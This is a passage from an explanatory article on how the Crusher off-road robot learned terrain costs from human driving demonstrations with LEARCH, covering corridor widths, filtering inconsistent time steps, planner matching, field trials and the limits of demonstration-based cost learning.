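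The group chose the corridor width by comparing validation losses for several widths. They scored planned paths against the original held-out demonstrations, without any corridor, so that widening the corridor could not improve the score by moving the test paths. On drawn paths, they tried widths of up to 15 cells. Narrow corridors worked better than no corridor, but the benefit disappeared as the corridors widened.

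On driven paths, they tried widths of up to 180 centimetres and found the same pattern, but the effect was small. All the validation losses lay between about 0.588 and 0.604, a difference of less than 3%. The plot for drawn paths covers a much wider range, from 0.42 to 0.60, although it is for a different set of paths. A person drawing on a satellite image can easily be several metres out, while an operator driving Crusher could see the ground and had to keep the vehicle safe. The drives may therefore have contained less of this kind of error.

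Ratliff and colleagues suggest making the corridor narrow where the exact position matters, such as at a gap between obstacles, and wide elsewhere. They also suggest that an expert who thinks two routes are equally good could mark a separate corridor for each.

Some current systems use a similar band for a different purpose. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* describes a network that learns from the GPS traces of unknown vehicles. To train the part that predicts routes, the program counts every pixel within five pixels of a trace as driven and treats the rest of the map as unlabelled, not as bad ground. If a vehicle passed close to a tree, the tree's pixels would count as driven too. The program doesn't look for a better path inside the band, whereas LEARCH's corridor lets the example move away from the tree.

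### Removing time steps that contradict the rest of a drive

Some errors are too large for a corridor to account for. For example, no nearby path would explain the early turn in the drive that met a dead end. A driver may also make a mistake or react to something the robot's sensors missed.

To find such moments, the group assumed that one person drives fairly consistently during a single drive. Silver and colleagues add that if this were false, there would be little point in learning from that person at all. A time step that conflicts with most of the others is then probably a bad example. The program works through each drive separately, before the main training:

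1. Train a cost function on all the time steps of the drive, using more complicated regressors than the final cost function will have.
2. Compute each time step's slack penalty, meaning the shortfall that remains after training.
3. Remove the time steps whose penalties are statistical outliers.

The main training then uses the remaining time steps from all the drives, with the simpler regressors.

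The temporary cost function has to be flexible because a large penalty can have two causes: the time step may contradict the others, or the cost function may be too simple to explain it. With linear regressors, for example, a moment when the driver avoids a tree trunk but crosses tall, sparse grass might look like an error. A more flexible function can distinguish the trunk from the grass, which lowers the penalty. If the penalty stays high, the example is more likely to be at fault.

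A cost function that is too flexible might instead lead the filter to keep bad time steps. If the function could assign a separate cost to every feature vector, it might explain a bad time step by some peculiarity in that step's features. The method works best on time steps like the one in the grass field, where both paths cross the same ground and no cost function can explain the driver's choice.

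Training on one drive at a time also avoids treating a difference in style as a mistake. If the program compared penalties across all three operators, the most cautious one's drives might stand out only because the other two took more risks. Filtering each drive separately leaves those differences in the data, so the final cost function is a compromise between them.

### The filtering test

Silver and colleagues tested the filter on a single drive, and it removed about 10% of the time steps. They trained one cost function on the whole drive and another on the remaining 90%, then calculated the training loss for both over that 90%.

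| | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | 0.532 | 0.596 |
| With filtering | 0.493 | 0.582 |

The training loss fell by 7%, but some improvement was expected because the second cost function no longer had to fit the conflicting time steps. The validation loss is the better test, and it fell by only about 2%.

Silver and colleagues take the difference of 0.014 as a sign of better generalisation. That is plausible, but a single drive is weak evidence, and another might have given a different result. Removing a random 10% of the time steps for comparison would have shown whether the choice of time steps mattered. The tests of all three corrections used recorded paths, so they don't show how much any one correction changed Crusher's driving.

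### Correct but unusual driving

The main risk of filtering is that it may remove driving that is correct but rare. Suppose a driver spends ten minutes crossing open grass and ten seconds steering around a half-hidden post. Those ten seconds might be the most valuable part of the recording, but a filter that removes 10% of the drive, or about one minute, could discard all of them.

Silver and colleagues accept that a removed example may have been correct and only looked inconsistent because of the robot's sensors or planner. They argue that removing it still helps, because the robot could not have learned from it anyway. For example, if a driver swerves around a post in the grass and the post doesn't appear in the features, LEARCH can explain the swerve only by changing the cost of grass, which makes the robot drive worse everywhere else.

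They also suggest that an expert review the removed time steps, which can show what the rest of the system is missing. If drivers repeatedly steer around ground that has the same features as ordinary grass, the perception software may need a new feature, such as one that detects mud or thin posts. If the removed examples are mostly tight turns, the planner may be unable to make them. The group dealt with part of that mismatch separately, by replacing the driver's path with a manoeuvre the planner could perform. The filter gives engineers a short list of such cases, which would be hard to find by watching hours of driving.

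But a large penalty doesn't prove that an example was impossible to learn from. The temporary cost function minimises the total shortfall over the drive, with limited complexity and rounds. It may fit hundreds of ordinary time steps well and ten unusual ones poorly, even if a different function could have fitted them all. The filter also relies on most of the driving being good. If a driver passes too close to trees for most of a drive and gives them proper room once, the program may remove the careful moment.

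Validation loss may not reveal the damage. Suppose rare manoeuvres make up 1% of the validation paths, and filtering makes the planner get all of them completely wrong when it previously got them right. The average loss would rise by only 0.01, less than the 0.014 by which filtering reduced it in the test. The engineers would catch the problem only if they carried out their review and recognised the driving as correct.

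Recent work on training robots to copy actions gives some support to this concern, though none of it tests LEARCH's filter. *CUPID* (2025) reports that intuitive measures of demonstration quality can be misleading, and that selecting data with them sometimes gave worse results than choosing at random. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) tested filtering demonstrations separately for each phase of a task. Across three manipulation tasks, this was never the best of the three strategies compared, and it was the worst on two tasks.

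Filtering can also protect rare behaviour. The method in *SCIZOR* (2025), like the Crusher filter, removes individual moments instead of whole demonstrations. It removes repetitive moments as well as poor ones, so rare but informative actions have more influence on training. In the ten-minute drive, it would remove some of the driving over open grass and keep the ten seconds around the post.

Another option is to judge demonstrations by how well a robot performs after learning from them. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, train a robot on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task, and train a classifier to tell its successes from its failures. They then filter the demonstrations with the classifier and retrain the robot on the rest, which raised its success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points compared with training on the full set.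 Their method doesn't assume that the most common behaviour is the best one, but the robot has to fail often enough for the classifier to learn to recognise failure. Repeated failures are much easier to allow with a robot arm than with a six-tonne vehicle driving among trees, whereas the Crusher filter needs only the recordings.

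## Training with the robot's own planner, and the field comparison

LEARCH produces costs that make one particular planner reproduce the demonstrations, not a universal measure of how bad terrain is. A different planner may need different costs to behave the same way.

Suppose a square field of bushes is 10 cells wide and has grass around its edge. To get from one corner to the opposite corner, the driver goes around the edge, over 20 cells of grass. Grass costs 1 per cell and bushes cost *b*. A planner that can move only up, down, left and right needs 20 steps to cross the bushes, so it goes around whenever *b* is more than 1. A planner that can also move diagonally crosses the bushes in 10 steps, a distance of about 14.1 cells, so it goes around only if *b* is more than about 1.41. If *b* is 1.2, the first planner chooses the driver's route, but the second chooses a route through the bushes.

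Silver and colleagues therefore insist that training use the vehicle's own planning system, configured the same way. If engineers change the planner, they have to train again, but they can reuse the old demonstrations.

### Counting distance and allowing for the robot's size

The visitation counts also have to match how the planner adds up costs. Counting one visit per cell is right for a planner that allows moves in only four directions. But many planners multiply a cell's cost by √2 when the path crosses it diagonally, because the diagonal is longer. A small increase in that cell's cost raises the path's total cost by √2 times that increase, so a diagonal crossing should count as √2 visits.

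Counting cells instead of distance can change a cost in the wrong direction. Suppose the planned path crosses 10 cells of gravel diagonally, a distance of 14.1, and the demonstration crosses 12 cells of gravel in a straight line. The difference in cells is 10 − 12 = −2, so LEARCH would lower the cost of gravel. The difference in distance is 14.1 − 12 = +2.1, so LEARCH should raise it. Lowering the cost of gravel would reduce the planned path's cost more than the demonstration's and increase the shortfall.

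Ratliff and colleagues apply the same rule to Crusher's global planner, Field D*. A Field D* path can travel any distance up to √2 cell widths through a cell, so the program adds that distance to the count.

Most planners also widen obstacles on the map before they plan, to allow for the robot's size. The cost of travelling a distance *d* through cell *x* then depends on the cells around it:

*d* × Σ *W*(*x*, *y*) *C*(*F*ᵧ), summed over the cells *y* near *x*.

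Each nearby cell should receive *d* × *W*(*x*, *y*) visits, where the weight *W* may be the same for every nearby cell or shrink with distance. A tree can therefore affect the update even if neither path touches it.

The form of widening greatly affects the costs that a demonstration implies. Suppose a tree in a field of grass fills a single cell and costs *T*. Grass costs 1, the planner moves in four directions, and the driver goes around the tree. Without widening, the planner has to move one cell aside to avoid the tree, which adds two cells to the path. If it uses a three-by-three block of cells around its position, it has to move two cells aside, which adds four.

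| How the planner computes a cell's cost | Extra cost of going straight | Extra cost of going around | Lowest *T* that makes it go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell alone | *T* − 1 | 2 | just over 3 |
| Average of the block | (*T* − 1)/3 | 4 | just over 13 |
| Highest cost in the block | 3(*T* − 1) | 4 | just over 2.3 |

If engineers trained without widening and got a tree cost of 5, a vehicle whose planner averages costs over the block would drive over the tree.

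Another drawback of using the highest cost in the block is that only the cell with that cost affects the planner, so only that cell should receive the visit. Suppose a driver avoids a spot where a rock and a bush lie side by side. The corrections go to whichever has the higher cost when training starts. If that is the bush, the rock's cost may never rise. Using the highest cost also makes the objective non-convex, as corridors do.

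### Why the local planner cannot copy a driver's path

The group trained the prior-map costs with Field D* alone, but the onboard costs also had to work with the local planner, which chose Crusher's movements. In each cycle, the local planner compared a fairly small number of short manoeuvres, and Crusher seldom finished one before the planner chose again.

The local planner can produce complicated driving through a series of these choices. To pass a rock, Crusher might begin a hard left turn, straighten out a few cycles later, and then turn right to get back on course. But the planner doesn't plan the whole sequence in one cycle. If each manoeuvre is a single steady curve, for example, none can bend left and then right as the driver's path does.

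The costs have to produce the right choice in each individual cycle, so Silver and colleagues reject comparing the driver's path with the path that Crusher would follow over many cycles. When the driver starts to swerve around a rock, the local planner must prefer a large turn to going straight. The cost of the rock therefore has to be high enough, and the cost of the ground under the whole turn low enough, even if later cycles would cut the turn short and Crusher would never reach most of that ground.

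Costs learned with the global planner tend to be too low for the local planner. Suppose the goal is 20 metres ahead over grass that costs 1 per metre, and a rock on the direct line adds *R* to the cost of driving straight. The driver steers closely around the rock on a path 22 metres long. The global planner, Field D*, ignores the vehicle's turning limits, so it can plan nearly the same path, and it does so once *R* is more than 2. Training might therefore stop with *R* at 3. The local planner's tightest manoeuvre around the rock gives a route of 26 metres, so it avoids the rock only if *R* is more than 6, and drives over it when *R* is 3.

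Training with the local planner removes this error but creates another. None of the planner's available manoeuvres matches the driver's path, so the example is unachievable and the visitation counts may never cancel. Suppose the 26-metre route also crosses three metres of tall grass, which the driver's path did not. Whenever the planner takes that route, LEARCH raises the cost of tall grass. Once the route over the rock has the lower cost, LEARCH raises the cost of the rock until the planner returns to the tall grass. Both costs can keep rising, although the driver never had to choose between rock and tall grass. Silver and colleagues describe such effects as noise in the cost function, which grows with the mismatch between the driver's path and what the planner can do.

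Part of the mismatch arises because the cost function scores only terrain. Drivers also have preferences about movement, such as gentle curves over sharp ones, which a terrain cost can't represent. The group planned to learn both kinds of preference together, and Silver later applied learning from demonstration to driving styles and manoeuvres in a doctoral thesis.

### Replacing the driver's path with a feasible manoeuvre

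If the program knew which manoeuvre best matched the driver's intention in each cycle, it could use that manoeuvre as the example and stop training when the planner chose it. An expert could supply this information, but even one choice per second would mean more than 3,000 choices for an hour of driving. The group instead used an automatic method, which comes from *Applied Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Natural Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009):

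1. Train a cost function with the global planner, which can follow the driver's path closely.
2. At each time step, use these costs to score every plan that the local planner could choose. The score is the plan's average cost plus a penalty for length.
3. Use the plan with the lowest score as the new example, and train the final cost function with the local planner.

The method scores routes by average cost because the global planner's costs are too low for total cost to work. In the rock example, leaving out the tall grass, driving over the rock has a lower total cost than going around it (23 against 26) but a higher average cost. A much longer route over the same grass would have the same average cost as the route around the rock, so the method also needs the length penalty. The table uses a penalty of 0.01 per metre and adds a 40-metre route with a wide turn.

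| Plan | Length (m) | Total cost | Average cost | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rock | 20 | 23 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Around the rock | 26 | 26 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Wide turn away from the rock | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The route around the rock has the lowest score and becomes the example. LEARCH then raises *R* above 6, so the local planner takes that route and the visitation counts cancel. If the penalty were above 0.025 per metre, the route over the rock would have the lowest score instead, and LEARCH would learn from a route the driver had deliberately avoided. The group set the penalty automatically by choosing the value that performed best on validation data.

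The score contains no term for distance from the driver's path. The driver's choices affect the new example only through the costs learned in step 1, so mistakes in those costs can carry over into the final cost function. If the global planner's costs didn't reflect the reason for a swerve, the new example might go straight where the driver swerved. Silver and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic. They say a plan with a low average cost isn't necessarily optimal but does cross desirable terrain.

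The final cost of the rock is also higher than the driver's path required, because it compensates for the local planner's coarse set of manoeuvres. If engineers later gave the planner tighter turns but kept *R* at 7, Crusher would still detour up to seven metres to avoid the rock, although the driver's choice showed only that a two-metre detour was worthwhile.

### Four cost functions in the field

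The group tested these ideas on Crusher with four onboard cost functions. One was the engineered function, which had been tuned for more than three years. The other three were learned from the operators' three kilometres of demonstrations: one with the global planner, one with the local planner, and one with the local planner and the replaced examples. Each cost function also affected how Crusher assessed more distant ground, because the far-range system learned from the local costs.

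Each system drove 295 trials, where a trial is the stretch from one waypoint to the next. The trials covered more than 150 kilometres in total. In the table, an asterisk marks a difference from the engineered system that Silver and colleagues report as statistically significant. Speed and turning rate are averages of the planner's commands.

| Cost function | Distance per trial (m) | Speed (m/s) | Turning rate (°/s) | Direction switches per metre | Motor current (A) | Safety e-stops per trial |
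|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 130.7 | 3.24 | 6.56 | 0.107 | 7.53 | 0.027 |
| Learned, global planner | 123.8* | 3.34* | 4.96* | 0.081* | 7.11* | 0.054* |
| Learned, local planner | 127.3 | 3.28 | 5.93* | 0.100 | 7.35 | 0.034 |
| Learned, local planner, replaced examples | 124.3* | 3.39* | 5.08* | 0.082* | 7.02* | 0.030 |

The group had scored the prior maps by terrain cost, but it could not score these runs that way because they tested the onboard cost function itself. It recorded physical measurements instead. Combining them into one score would have required choosing weights by hand, which was the problem the research was meant to solve.

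With the costs trained for the global planner, Crusher drove faster and turned and backed up less, but its supervisors ordered twice as many safety e-stops. Silver and colleagues judge this system too aggressive and attribute this to obstacle costs that were too low for the local planner, as in the rock example.

Training with the local planner brought Crusher's driving close to that of the engineered system. The main difference was that it turned about 10% less. Replacing the examples had a larger effect. Crusher's commanded speed was 5% higher than with the engineered system, its turning rate was 23% lower, and it switched direction 23% less often. Its motors also drew 7% less current and its suspension moved about 2% less, which both suggest lower wear. If the vehicle kept to the commanded speeds, the average trial took about 37 seconds instead of 40.

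Average vertical acceleration worsened, however, rising from 0.696 to 0.706 metres per second squared. The increase was also statistically significant, but it was only 1.4%, and driving faster over the same ground could account for it.

The differences are unlikely to be mostly due to chance. Silver and colleagues compared each of three learned systems with the engineered one on 12 measurements, and 22 of the 36 comparisons were significant. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about two. But the measurements overlap. A vehicle that turns less will also have lower sideways speed and acceleration, so the 22 results are not independent.

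The increase in speed is less certain than the reduction in turning. In an earlier account of the experiment, presented in August 2009, Silver and colleagues give the same average speeds and distances for the engineered system and the final learned one. There, the p-value is 0.15 for speed and 0.07 for distance, so neither difference is significant at the 5% level, while the p-value for turning rounds to zero. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the systems were the same.) The 2010 paper marks the differences in speed and distance as significant. It compares the systems waypoint by waypoint, so its test may have matched trials over the same stretch of ground, which would remove some of the variation due to terrain difficulty.

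The trials also tested only part of Crusher's task. They averaged about 125 metres of driving, whereas waypoints in the programme were 200 metres to two kilometres apart, according to Bagnell and colleagues. Short stretches are a good test of how Crusher handled nearby bushes and rocks, but a weaker test of whether the onboard costs led to good choices over long routes.

### Whether the learned system was as safe

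Multiplying the e-stop rates by 295 trials gives almost exact whole numbers: 8 stops for the engineered system, 16 for the system trained with the global planner, 10 for the one trained with the local planner, and 9 for the one trained with the local planner and replaced examples. The 2009 account confirms that the rates are per trial, since it lists the engineered system's 8 stops as 0.027 per waypoint. It lists 10 stops for the learned system, but its other figures for that system match the one with replaced examples. That system had 9 stops according to the 2010 paper, so one of the two papers must be off by one stop.

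Silver and colleagues say that the final system maintained a "seemingly equal level of safety", because the difference between 8 and 9 stops was not statistically significant. But there were too few stops to rule out a large difference. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the learned system's stop rate to the engineered system's runs from about 0.4 to 2.9, so in the long run the learned system could have fewer than half as many stops as the engineered system, or nearly three times as many.

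Settling this would have taken a much larger experiment. If the learned system really caused 50% more stops, the group would have needed about 2,800 trials, or roughly 350 kilometres of driving, per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is more than nine times what it did.

Even the doubling from 8 to 16 stops is weaker evidence than its asterisk implies. An ordinary two-sided test on those totals gives a p-value between 0.10 and 0.15, depending on the method. The group may have used a one-sided test, or again matched trials over the same ground. The result is still believable, because costs trained for the global planner should be too low for the local one.

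The comparison between the two most aggressive learned systems is harder to interpret. The final system was almost the same as the one trained with the global planner on speed, turning and direction switches. Silver and colleagues consider the final system's driving an improvement and the other's too risky, mainly because the final system had 9 stops and the other had 16. However, they tested each learned system only against the engineered one. Comparing 9 with 16 directly gives a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could explain the gap. The final system did have slightly lower motor current, roll and suspension movement, which is consistent with gentler driving.

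This uncertainty affects the explanation for the reduced turning. Silver and colleagues suggest that the engineered function assigned high costs to harmless ground more often, and that Crusher turned hard to avoid it. Replacing the examples would then have helped by reducing noise in the learned costs, so that Crusher avoided real obstacles but not harmless ground. This explanation is reasonable if the learned system was just as safe, but if it was somewhat less safe, some of the engineered system's extra turns may have avoided real hazards.

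Safety e-stops also depend on the supervisor's judgement. A supervisor may stop the vehicle when it would have avoided a collision on its own, or wait longer with a familiar system than with a new one. E-stops are still the most direct measure of danger in the experiment, since roll, pitch and motor current mostly measure how hard the vehicle was working.

The group drew different conclusions from nearly the same numbers in its two accounts. In 2009 it claimed similar performance with far less human work, and in 2010 it claimed a slight improvement. The 2009 claim fits the evidence better, though the test could have missed a difference in safety between the two systems.

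### Comparing the human effort

The version-control logs record 145 changes to the structure of the engineered function, such as adding or rewriting a rule, and more than 300 changes to its parameters. That is nearly three changes a week over three years. The logs leave out the many changes that engineers tried but did not keep. Silver and colleagues estimate that students, staff and faculty spent hundreds of hours on this work.

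Collecting the demonstrations took a few hours, and the group describes the time saved as "orders of magnitude". If tuning took 300 hours and collection took four, for example, the ratio would be 75, nearly two orders of magnitude.

As with the prior maps, these hours exclude the work of producing the features, which both approaches needed. The learned function also benefited from the same three years of development. Engineers had improved the features while using the engineered function, and probably learned from its problems which features were missing. Someone who started tuning by hand with the finished features and planner might have needed far fewer hours.

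The hours for the learned function also leave out the time spent developing the learning system. The group had to invent the algorithms, write software that replayed old sensor data, and connect the training program to Crusher's planners. It also had to devise corrections for imperfect drivers and find a way to replace examples that the local planner couldn't follow. This took several years of research. Another team could reuse the methods but would still have to connect them to its own perception software and planner, a step that hand tuning doesn't require.

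For a single vehicle with stable software, hand tuning might therefore have taken less work in total. The advantage of learning grows each time the features or the terrain change, because the team can retrain with little or no new driving. It still has to test the result on the vehicle.

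## What driving examples leave unspecified

A demonstration rules out some cost functions but never narrows the choice to one. Bagnell notes that infinitely many reward functions (cost functions with the sign reversed) generally lead to the same behaviour. There may be no true cost function, because people don't drive as perfect optimisers in a planner's simplified world. Ratliff and colleagues therefore designed LEARCH to reproduce the driving without assuming that the driver was minimising any cost. Where the driving doesn't determine a cost, the learned value depends on factors such as the starting costs, the type of regressor and the engineers' choice of features.

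### Costs in different units

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number does not change which route the planner picks, so two cost functions can each produce good routes while using different scales. This causes problems when the robot combines their costs into one map.

A prior map might give grass a cost of 1 per metre while the onboard function gives it a cost of 4. A ridge hides a grassy hollow from the sensors, so the hollow keeps its prior-map cost. The robot can reach a point beyond the ridge over 20 metres of visible grass, or over 8 metres of visible grass and 20 metres of hollow. If both used the prior map's scale, the routes would cost 20 and 28. On the fused map they cost 80 and 52, so the robot takes the longer route through the hidden hollow. If the onboard costs were too low instead, the robot would make long detours to stay on ground it could see.

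Dynamic LEARCH fixes the costs of unseen ground and fits the visible costs to them. But a demonstration helps set the scale of the visible costs only if the driver accepted costlier visible ground to shorten the unseen part of the route, or the reverse. Suppose unseen ground costs 1 per metre, and a driver crosses 10 metres of visible bushes instead of 10 metres of visible grass because the grass route has 15 more metres of unseen ground. Bushes can then cost at most 1.5 per metre more than grass. If other drives have shown that bushes cost three times as much as grass, grass can cost at most 0.75 per metre. If both routes had crossed the same distance of unseen ground, its cost would have cancelled out of the comparison, leaving the scale undetermined.

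When few drives involve a choice between visible and unseen ground, the scale of the learned costs depends largely on how training was set up. LEARCH starts every visible cell at a cost of 1, so giving unseen ground a cost of 5 instead of 1 makes the robot favor visible ground much more strongly, and training may not fully undo this. Balanced weighting makes the starting level harder to change. The size of the loss also affects the scale, because the margin requires a certain gap between the costs of two paths, and very low costs can't produce a large gap.

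### Ground that no example covers

LEARCH corrects the cost of ground that a demonstration or a planned path crosses. It estimates the cost of all other ground by generalising from ground with similar features.

Suppose the features record only the height and density of material above the ground, and no training drive goes near a pond. A pond is flat with nothing standing on it, so its features match those of bare dirt. If bare dirt has one of the lowest costs on the map, so does the pond, and the robot will drive into the water whenever that shortens its route.

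Terrain can also lie outside the range of the training data. Suppose the training drives included vegetation with densities from 0 to 4 on some scale, and a linear regressor produced the cost function exp(0.5 × density). The cost at a density of 4 is 7.4. For a thicket with a density of 10, the same formula gives 148, although no driver ever had to choose whether to avoid one that dense. A small decision tree fitted to the same drives might treat every density above 3 alike and give the thicket a cost of about 7. The two functions could score equally well on every available path, yet a robot using the first would accept a detour about 20 times as long to avoid the thicket. The engineer set this difference by choosing the regressor, probably without knowing it. Validation drives from the same places wouldn't reveal it, because they contain no such thickets either.

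One response is to make the robot cautious about unfamiliar terrain. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) describes a method that estimates the uncertainty in each weight of a linear reward function after a few demonstrations. In simulation, a robot using the method avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three scenarios and took less risk than related methods in all three, without extra demonstrations. Some neural-network systems also estimate their own uncertainty. However, a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid harmless terrain, and it needs new information to learn which unfamiliar terrain is safe.

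### Asking for particular demonstrations

Another response is to let the learning system ask the driver for specific demonstrations. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012), in *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, point out that learning from demonstration still leaves the expert to work out which demonstrations would be most useful. They developed two methods for choosing what to request, one that looks for situations that are new to the current system and another that looks for situations it is uncertain about. They report that the methods improved generalisation and reduced the expert's work.

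The thicket is novel because nothing in the training data resembles it, so it would be useful to request a route from a point on one side to a point on the other.

The robot has met the bushes from the start of this account before, but it is still uncertain about their cost, because the two drives showed only that bushes cost between 2.5 and 5 times as much per metre as grass. A good request would make the driver choose between crossing 40 metres of bushes and taking a 150-metre detour over grass. The two options cost the same if the ratio is 3.75, the midpoint of the range, so either choice halves the range. Five requests chosen this way would narrow the range to a width of less than 0.1. A drive with a 60-metre detour would add nothing, because the earlier drives already imply that the driver would take it.

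Real drivers would give less exact answers. With the request that halves the range, the two routes may seem about equally good to the driver, who might choose differently on another day. The requests that are most informative in theory can therefore get the least reliable answers, and a team would probably need to repeat some of them.

Neither kind of request would reveal the pond. Its features match those of bare dirt, so it doesn't appear novel, and if the drives included plenty of bare dirt, the pond's estimated cost isn't uncertain either. Requests can fill gaps in the examples, but the system needs a new feature to distinguish two kinds of ground that its existing features describe identically.

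The timing of the learner's requests for help also matters. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which the learner acts on its own, hands control to an expert when it reaches an unfamiliar or uncertain state, and takes control back afterwards, which tends to be time-consuming. The paper's own learner instead requests whole demonstrations where its policy is uncertain. This approach has so far been tested on three simulated navigation tasks. It would also suit a vehicle like Crusher, because an operator could record several demonstrations in one session instead of standing by throughout training.

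### Turning and reversing

A terrain cost is the same whichever way the vehicle crosses the ground, so it can't represent a dislike of sharp turns or reversing. Suppose a driver turns around on open grass by making a wide loop of 25 metres, although a three-point turn would cover only 15. The three-point turn has the lower total cost for any positive cost of grass, so the loop is an unachievable example. With either ordinary or balanced weighting, the robot doesn't learn that the driver prefers not to reverse.

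The general theory behind LEARCH can handle this because Ratliff and colleagues define costs over pairs of states and actions, so the cost of a step can depend on what the vehicle does as well as where it is. Suppose grass costs 1 per metre and each change between forward and reverse costs *r*. The three-point turn has two such changes and costs 15 + 2*r*, so the driver's loop implies that *r* is more than 5. The training loop is almost the same, but it counts visits to state-action pairs instead of cells. However, the planner must track the vehicle's heading and whether it is reversing, which a planner that searches only over grid positions doesn't do.

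On Crusher, the group learned costs only for places. In their 2010 paper, Silver and colleagues write that poorly modelling motion preferences harms a robot's performance as much as poorly modelling terrain preferences. They mention that Pieter Abbeel and others briefly studied motion preferences for driving in a parking lot in 2008, but separately from the problem of interpreting terrain.

The two kinds of preference are better learned together because their costs have to share a scale, as the costs of seen and unseen ground do. In the example, *r* = 6 is enough to make the robot choose the loop. If engineers later retrained the terrain costs and the cost of grass became 2 per metre, the loop would cost 50 and the three-point turn 42, so the robot would start reversing again.

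In *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) describe the usual method, in which experts on the system adjust its many parameters by hand and check the results in simulation, on recorded data and in the field. They instead had an expert demonstrate the preferred driving and let the system set the parameters itself. They compared the two approaches in simulation and on a real autonomous vehicle, and found that learning gave better performance with less of the expert's time. Silver's thesis describes tests of its methods on several mobile robots.

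Driving style is harder to judge than choice of terrain. A hard turn may save time and be quite safe, but wear out the tyres and suspension. Which of two styles is better therefore depends on how much the person judging cares about time and wear.

### Resembling the driver or driving well

The same difficulty affects terrain costs, because a driver's choice can serve several aims at once. Suppose a driver goes 60 metres around a patch of tall grass instead of 40 metres through it. The driver may be worried about hidden rocks, expect the grass to slow the vehicle down, or want to spare the suspension. In each case, LEARCH assigns tall grass a cost per metre more than 1.5 times that of open ground. If an operator later wants the robot to accept more wear but no more danger, the cost function has no separate term for wear that the operator could reduce. The team would need new demonstrations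 from drivers following those priorities.

Defining when the robot has learned successfully is also difficult. Bagnell describes two standards in common use. Abbeel and Ng's standard is that the robot should do as well as the teacher by the teacher's own reward function, even if nobody can identify that function. The standard used in maximum margin planning is that the robot should agree with what the teacher did, whether or not the teacher had a consistent aim. The standards are closely related, since methods such as maximum margin planning can also give guarantees about the teacher's reward function if such a function exists.

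Validation loss measures how closely a planned path resembles the driver's, which can differ sharply from how safe it is. For example, a planned path of 200 cells might match the driver's exactly except for five cells, where it runs a metre to one side and hits a stump. With a scale σ of 10 metres, its loss would be below 0.001, which is almost perfect. A robot that found a safer route than the driver's would get a worse score for departing from the driver's path.

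Bagnell acknowledges that people often want something other than imitation, such as the lowest possible chance of a crash. For robots that copy actions, one option is to train on an estimate of how hard it would be for the teacher to recover from each mistake. Steering a little wide would then carry almost no penalty in a meadow but a large one beside a cliff. Training this way can take much more data and computation than simple imitation.

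A team could also start from demonstrations and then improve the robot's behaviour on some other measure. Bagnell cites a 1999 driving-simulator experiment that used reinforcement learning to improve a speed controller while keeping it close to the human example. But someone has to define the measure, which for off-road driving means deciding how much speed, wear and risk should count. A main reason for using demonstrations was that drivers couldn't put these weightings into words.

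Silver and colleagues declined to combine their field measurements into a single score for this reason, calling any such weights "essentially arbitrary". With costs trained for the global planner, Crusher had about one more safety e-stop than with the engineered costs for every two minutes it saved, assuming it kept to its commanded speeds. On those two measures alone, the learned system would rank higher only if an e-stop were weighted as less than about two minutes of delay.

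Keeping the measurements separate was more honest, but readers had to weight them themselves. The group also implied a view about how much risk a given gain in speed is worth when it judged this system too aggressive.

### What people still chose by hand

Learning spared engineers hundreds of direct adjustments to the costs, but they still made a number of decisions that affect the result.

Engineers designed most of the features, and some features already contained a judgement about terrain. Silver and colleagues show an example from Crusher's onboard system in which the inputs include a classification of solid material alongside heights and densities. Before any driver gave a demonstration, somebody had therefore decided that solidity was worth detecting.

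Engineers also chose the training and validation losses. If both reward closeness to the driver's path, a low validation loss can show that LEARCH produces paths close to the driver's, but not that closeness is the right objective.

The planner and the cost of unseen ground were human choices too, and the learned costs depend on both.

The group used validation data to automate some of the smaller choices, such as the corridor width, but people chose the corridor rule and which options to try.

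The choice of expert may matter most. On the same satellite image, the planner learned to follow roads from one demonstrated path and to stay in the trees from another. Crusher's onboard costs came from three safety operators, and people used to protecting the vehicle may drive it more cautiously than someone whose main concern is arriving on time. LEARCH cannot detect that a driver is unsuitable for the task. If the same people also supply the validation drives, a low loss on those drives shows only that the robot drives like them.

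### Why the group still preferred demonstrations

Silver and colleagues argue for demonstration using the idea from decision theory that a person's preferences are, in principle, a ranking of all available options. A robot has unlimited possible plans, so nobody can write out the full ranking, but a driver can provide parts of it. Each demonstration ranks one path above every other path between the same two points, which further narrows the set of acceptable cost functions.

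They then define the right cost function as the simplest one that satisfies these limits. They argue that its simplicity gives a theoretical reason to expect good behaviour in new places, whereas a hand-tuned function can easily overfit.

Most of the gaps described here also affect hand-tuned costs. An engineer who sets a cost for tall grass also blends safety, speed and wear, usually without recording how, and a hand-written formula also has to extrapolate to terrain that nobody tested. With demonstrations, each constraint on the costs comes from a recorded decision that another engineer can examine and dispute, which is a good argument for using preferences that drivers actually showed.

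Simplicity is a weaker reason for choosing a cost function when the terrain is missing from the examples. Which function is simplest depends on the regressor and on how the engineers measure complexity, and the linear function and the tree gave very different costs for the same thicket. A simple function can also be dangerously wrong, as it was for the pond.

For known hazards, a written rule can be better than a demonstration. An engineer can require the cost assigned to water to be at least 50 times that of grass, without anyone having to drive near a pond. Maximum margin planning can use such rules alongside demonstrations, but the method still needs a feature that distinguishes water from dirt.

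## Neural-network cost maps and costs learned without a driver

Later systems leave much of the feature design to a neural network, which takes in a stack of sensor maps and outputs a cost for every cell.

Most of these methods use a fully convolutional network. It applies the same small filters across the whole map, so each cell's cost depends on its neighbours as well as on its own measurements. For example, a network can learn to tell from a height map whether a 20-centimetre dip is a hole or part of a long rut. Crusher's engineers had to build such context into the features by hand, for instance by adding blurred copies of a satellite image.

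Like LEARCH, the training loop starts by comparing planned visits with demonstrated ones. LEARCH then fits a regressor to the differences, whereas this program backpropagates them through the network and changes every weight slightly, so the features and the costs improve together.

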